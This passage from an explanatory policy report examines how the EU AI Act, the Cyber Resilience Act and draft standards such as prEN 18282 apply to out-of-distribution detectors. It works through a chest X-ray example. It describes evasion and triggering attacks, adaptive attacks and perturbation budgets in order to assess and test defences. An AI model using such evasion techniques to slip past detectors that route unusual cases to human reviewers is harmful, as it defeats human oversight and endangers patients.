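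A further exception covers medical devices, whose providers report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations under the AI Act. Other harm falls under the rules for medical devices. Reports about a scan-reading system under attack may therefore go to a different place from reports about a credit-scoring system.

With these limits, the reporting duty is unlikely to produce a full record of attacks on OOD detectors. Providers can keep failed attacks, short stoppages and costly but harmless floods of referrals private. A provider also has to recognise a link between its system and the harm, which may be difficult after an evasion attack that raised no flag.

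A provider that does report a serious incident must inform the authorities before its investigation changes the detector in any way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. The draft mentions software updates and configuration changes as examples, so a new threshold might count. A provider could avoid some of this difficulty by saving the inputs, scores and settings first.

The start date of the reporting duty is also unclear in practice. The amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the reporting duty in Article 73. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its start date as 2 August 2026. The duty has probably begun formally but has little effect until the classification rules apply.

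### When a certificate counts as compliance

A provider can sometimes rely on evidence prepared under another law. Under Article 42(2), authorities must presume that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from an EU cybersecurity scheme under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, and the Official Journal has published a reference to that scheme. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers.

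That condition matters for OOD detectors because a certificate might show that a provider encrypts stored data and controls who can log in, without anyone having tested the detector on altered images. Such a certificate would support no presumption about evasion or triggering. An operator who wants to rely on a certificate needs to check which attacks the assessors tried and whether they tested the detector or only the software around it.

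The other route is the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of hardware and software products. The 2026 amendment added Article 42(3), under which high-risk systems count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if they satisfy the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. Those conditions are that the product and the manufacturer's processes must meet that law's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

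This route existed before the new paragraph. According to the amendment's preamble, the EU repeated the rule in the AI Act to make it more visible and did not intend to change how the two laws work together. The preamble also limits the effect to requirements that the declaration of conformity covers, so a manufacturer can't replace an analysis of adversarial inputs with a general statement that its product is secure.

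The Cyber Resilience Act, however, treats availability as part of security. Its essential requirements include protecting a product's basic functions against denial-of-service attacks. If forced referrals count as such an attack, a manufacturer would have to consider them under both laws. Otherwise, its declaration could leave out triggering and still be complete. The choice between the narrow and broad readings would then determine what the manufacturer has to test.

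Both routes cover only Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so its accuracy and robustness requirements still apply. A manufacturer with a valid certificate would still have to show that ordinary faults don't set off the fallback too often. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and motor vehicles, which have their own security rules, so the makers of some of the most safety-critical detectors can't use it.

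Providers can also gain a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard. The draft European standard prEN 18282, on cybersecurity for AI systems, is meant to provide this presumption for Article 15, but it can do so only after the Official Journal publishes a reference to the final version.

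## Standards and tests for showing that a detector is secure enough

Article 15 does not set a minimum level of security under attack, so providers need technical standards that describe what to test and how good the results must be. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is the most relevant to attacks on detectors, but its requirements are not public. For now, a provider that wants to test an OOD detector has to combine methods from published research.

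### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the public parts of prEN 18282, including the scope, the table of contents and many of the definitions. The scope covers measures against inputs that make a model err and against the other attacks named in Article 15(5). According to the scope, the standard will give objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal.

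The table of contents lists a section on "adversarial attacks or model evasion", which sorts measures by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control an attack. A later section on testing has headings for choosing attacks, designing tests, stating what the attacker knows and setting acceptance criteria. The acceptance criteria take up less than a page, but the table of contents doesn't show whether they include numerical limits.

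The public text does not mention OOD detectors or false alarms. Its definitions still matter for both kinds of attack:

- An adversarial example is an input with a small change "compared to a typical or expected input" that causes very different and unwanted behaviour. This fits triggering well, because the attacker starts from a familiar input. It fits evasion less well, because a novel input is not typical to begin with.
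- Model evasion is any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on certain inputs. The term is broader than "evasion attack" as used for OOD detectors. It covers both directions, since accepting familiar inputs and flagging novel ones are both correct behaviour.
- Availability means that authorised users can access and use something on demand. An event that compromises a system's availability counts as a cybersecurity incident.

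These definitions support the broad reading of Article 15, under which triggering attacks are a security problem. A doctor who asks for an automatic result and keeps getting referrals arguably can't use the system on demand. But the system is still running, so the definition of availability doesn't settle the question. A draft standard also can't bind a court.

The draft also defines an AI model broadly, as a computational model that turns input data into outputs such as predictions or decisions. ConfGuard's monitor, which applies a fixed rule about engine wear, would probably qualify, although this was doubtful under the Act alone.

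If a particular technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft's introduction lets providers use another measure and justify it in their technical documentation. A provider could try to use this to replace a hardened detector with limits on referrals, but it would need evidence that the limits work.

#### When the standard could take effect

The public enquiry on prEN 18282 opened in mid-May 2026. It ran until 15 July in Germany, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry for the draft by the German standards body DIN. In June, the draft's catalogue entry listed it as under enquiry and gave 12 January 2027 as its publication date. It is unclear whether the draft has since passed the enquiry.

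If it has, CEN and CENELEC may be able to publish it without a further vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows this for AI standards after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If the measure applies to prEN 18282, a request to add tests for false alarms would not change the first edition.

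After prEN 18282 is published, the Official Journal still has to cite it. The Journal has already cited EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported in October. CEN and CENELEC had planned to start the enquiry on EN 18286 in late 2025, so the process from enquiry to citation took about a year. At the same pace, the Journal could cite prEN 18282 around mid-2027, a few months before Article 15 first applies.

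Outsiders can buy the draft but can't easily follow how the committees write it. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Companion drafts and other guidance

The robustness standard seems to be further behind. CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists with a start date of May 2025. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness is now a separate project, prEN 18229-5, which DIN lists with a start date of 4 August 2026. The entry includes no draft text, so it is too early to say whether the standard will mention OOD detectors, false alarms or availability.

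ETSI, a third European standards organisation, has already finished a general security standard for AI, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. It does not mention OOD detectors or false alarms, and it does not name availability as a security goal.

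Several of ETSI's provisions would still help secure a detector. Developers who offer outsiders a programming interface must protect it against attacks, for example by limiting how often someone can query the model. ETSI also recommends independent security testers and monitoring for sudden changes in a system's behaviour, which could include a jump in the referral rate. None of these provisions specifies how many attacks may succeed.

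Spain's AI supervisor comes closer to describing an OOD detector. In a non-binding guide to robustness, AESIA (2025) states that a high-risk system must be able to detect when it is operating outside the range of inputs its purpose allows. The system should alert the people responsible when its robustness is compromised. If they do not respond within a safe time, it should be able to shut down automatically.

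This rule could help an attacker who sets off the detector on purpose. If false alarms arrive faster than staff can answer them, the unanswered alerts may shut down the whole system. A provider that follows the guide therefore needs to test what happens when many alerts arrive at once.

In one of AESIA's examples, the provider tests a system that identifies false reports by randomly changing 5% of the words in each report and checking whether the results stay stable. A system could pass this robustness test and still fail against the RedHerring attack, in which the words are chosen deliberately.

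### The case for standards that depend on context

*Lost in Vagueness*, the 2025 paper that criticised the Act's wording, makes a similar complaint about the planned robustness standards. It mainly argues that nobody can assess a system's robustness without first specifying which part of its performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

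The Commission's research centre wanted a few general requirements that are clear enough to apply to particular systems. *Lost in Vagueness* describes this combination as hardly feasible. If a standard is too general, each provider can choose its own tests and thresholds, and compliance may become superficial.

Under the proposed solution, general standards would define shared terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the changes its systems are likely to face. The standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks. Providers could add methods and experience to it between formal updates. Regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise trials under realistic conditions, would supplement these tests.

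The argument is persuasive for the size of the perturbation budget. A limit of 8/255 per pixel doesn't apply to a loan application, which has no pixels, and may be wrong for an X-ray. But even a general standard could require separate evasion and triggering results for every OOD detector.

A shared repository would also need someone to check what providers add. If a provider added a test like OSAD's, which attacked only the classifier, as recommended practice, other providers could repeat the mistake and still appear to comply.

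### What makes an attack test credible

Research on classifiers offers more detailed testing advice than the public text of any of these standards. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews nine sources on adversarial evaluation and identifies several reasons why defences look stronger than they are. Some defences give the attacker misleading gradients, some use randomness that the test samples too few times, and some are tested against only one kind of alteration.

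These problems have had large effects. Re-testing more than 50 defences with AutoAttack gave lower accuracy under attack than the original tests in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. In Talluri's tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, average robustness across several kinds of alteration was 23.5 points higher than robustness against the worst kind. An attacker can choose the worst kind, so an assessor should ask for that result as well as the average.

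For defences that use randomness, Talluri suggests at least 50 random draws in each evaluation, but the adaptive attack on ROSS used only five noisy copies. The review also cites work in which defences that clean images with a diffusion model collapsed once the attacker computed the gradients correctly. That result adds to the doubts about DISTRO, which uses the same kind of cleaning step.

Talluri is a single independent researcher, and much of the evidence in the review concerns classifiers rather than OOD detectors.

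### What an assessor would need

The table lists six kinds of evidence that an assessor could reasonably request. The list is inferred from the experiments and the Act's general wording, and no public standard prescribes it.

| Evidence | Closest published tests | Standards and official guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate results for evasion and triggering | ATD and ROSS, on small photographs | Not in the public text |
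| Miss and false-alarm rates at the deployed threshold | Miss rates for ODIN; false-alarm rates for RedHerring and ConfGuard, which tested other kinds of detector | prEN 18282 has a heading for acceptance criteria |
| Adaptive attacks on the detector's score | ATD and AROS; a limited test of ROSS | prEN 18282 has a heading for the attacker's knowledge; ETSI recommends independent testers |
| A justified perturbation budget | 8/255 on photographs, because people can hardly see the change | No public value |
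| Physical or black-box attacks, where realistic | Corrupted copies against OOD detectors; online queries and printed signs against classifiers | ETSI requires protection for interfaces but specifies no such test |
| The fallback's behaviour under load | ConfGuard's estimate of planners' costs | AESIA asks for speed and capacity targets, but for the computer system |

Researchers have come closest to supplying the first and third items. Someone testing a new image detector can copy the 2022 re-test and add a fixed threshold. This adds almost no work, because the tester already has every score and only needs to count how many fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

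Justifying the budget takes more work, because the provider has to describe a plausible attacker and say whether anyone looks at the accepted inputs. If nobody does, the provider can't defend a small budget by arguing that people would notice larger changes.

Unlike the others, the last item concerns people as much as software. In its guide, AESIA asks providers to set targets for the number of requests per hour and the delay before each answer, and to test whether the system meets them on the hardware it will use. A system could meet both targets by sending every case to a human within milliseconds, so an assessor would also need to know how long cases then wait for a reviewer.

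### Example: sorting chest X-rays

In this example with invented numbers, a hospital uses a model to sort 1,000 chest X-rays a day into urgent and routine cases. An OOD detector sends unfamiliar scans, such as those from a new type of scanner, to radiologists for manual sorting. Without an attack, it flags 5% of scans, or 50 a day, and the radiologists have time to sort 90 a day.

#### Existing tests on medical images

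Published studies cover parts of this case. *Lost in Vagueness* compares two of them. In the first, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. In the second, researchers used six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, to test a model that recognises kidney cancer in tissue images.

The tuberculosis study uses the same type of image as the hospital but doesn't test any attacks. The attacks in the cancer study target a classifier. A provider that cited both studies would still have no evidence that its OOD detector withstands either kind of attack.

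The AROS test on brain scans is closer because it attacked an OOD detector. But it altered both familiar and novel scans, so its AUROC does not show which kind of attack did more damage.

#### Setting a limit for triggering

If an attacker alters m scans, the hospital's radiologists can keep up as long as the detector flags no more than a fraction 0.05 + 40/m of those scans. The detector would have flagged 5% of them without the alterations, and the radiologists can review 40 more cases.

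| Familiar scans altered per day | Highest share the detector may flag |
|---|---|
| 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 200 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

A detector that flags 40% of the attacker's images would be acceptable by this measure if the attacker controls one scanner that produces 100 images a day, but it would overwhelm the radiologists if the attacker has access to the hospital's whole image archive. This supports the argument that a useful standard can't set one limit for every system, but a standard could still set a common method for calculating the limit.

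A hospital can't work out its own false-alarm rate under attack from published AUROC values. To measure it, the provider would have to attack familiar X-rays, apply the hospital's threshold and count how many are flagged.

#### Setting a limit for evasion

The acceptable evasion rate depends on what happens to a patient whose unfamiliar scan wrongly enters the routine queue, not on staffing. If the delay could be fatal, the hospital may want fewer than 1% of altered unfamiliar scans to get past the detector.

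Testing that claim takes a few hundred scans. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent scans would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test with no failures is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1% for that attack and that kind of novel scan. The result does not cover stronger attacks or unusual scans that the testers did not include. No detector hardened for photographs has come close to a 1% failure rate under a strong attack on its score at 8/255.

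#### The budget and the review team

The provider would also have to choose a new budget. Many X-ray files store 4,096 levels of brightness instead of 256, so a change of 8/255 of the full range is about 128 levels. A radiologist who increases the contrast might see it, but scans that pass the detector may wait hours before anyone looks at them. Radiologists could help set the budget by checking altered scans on their usual screens.

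The hospital could run a drill with archived scans to find out how radiologists would cope with the extra cases. If an attacker altered 100 familiar scans and the detector flagged 95 of them, the radiologists would receive 140 cases instead of 50. The drill could measure how long urgent cases wait and how soon someone notices the attack.
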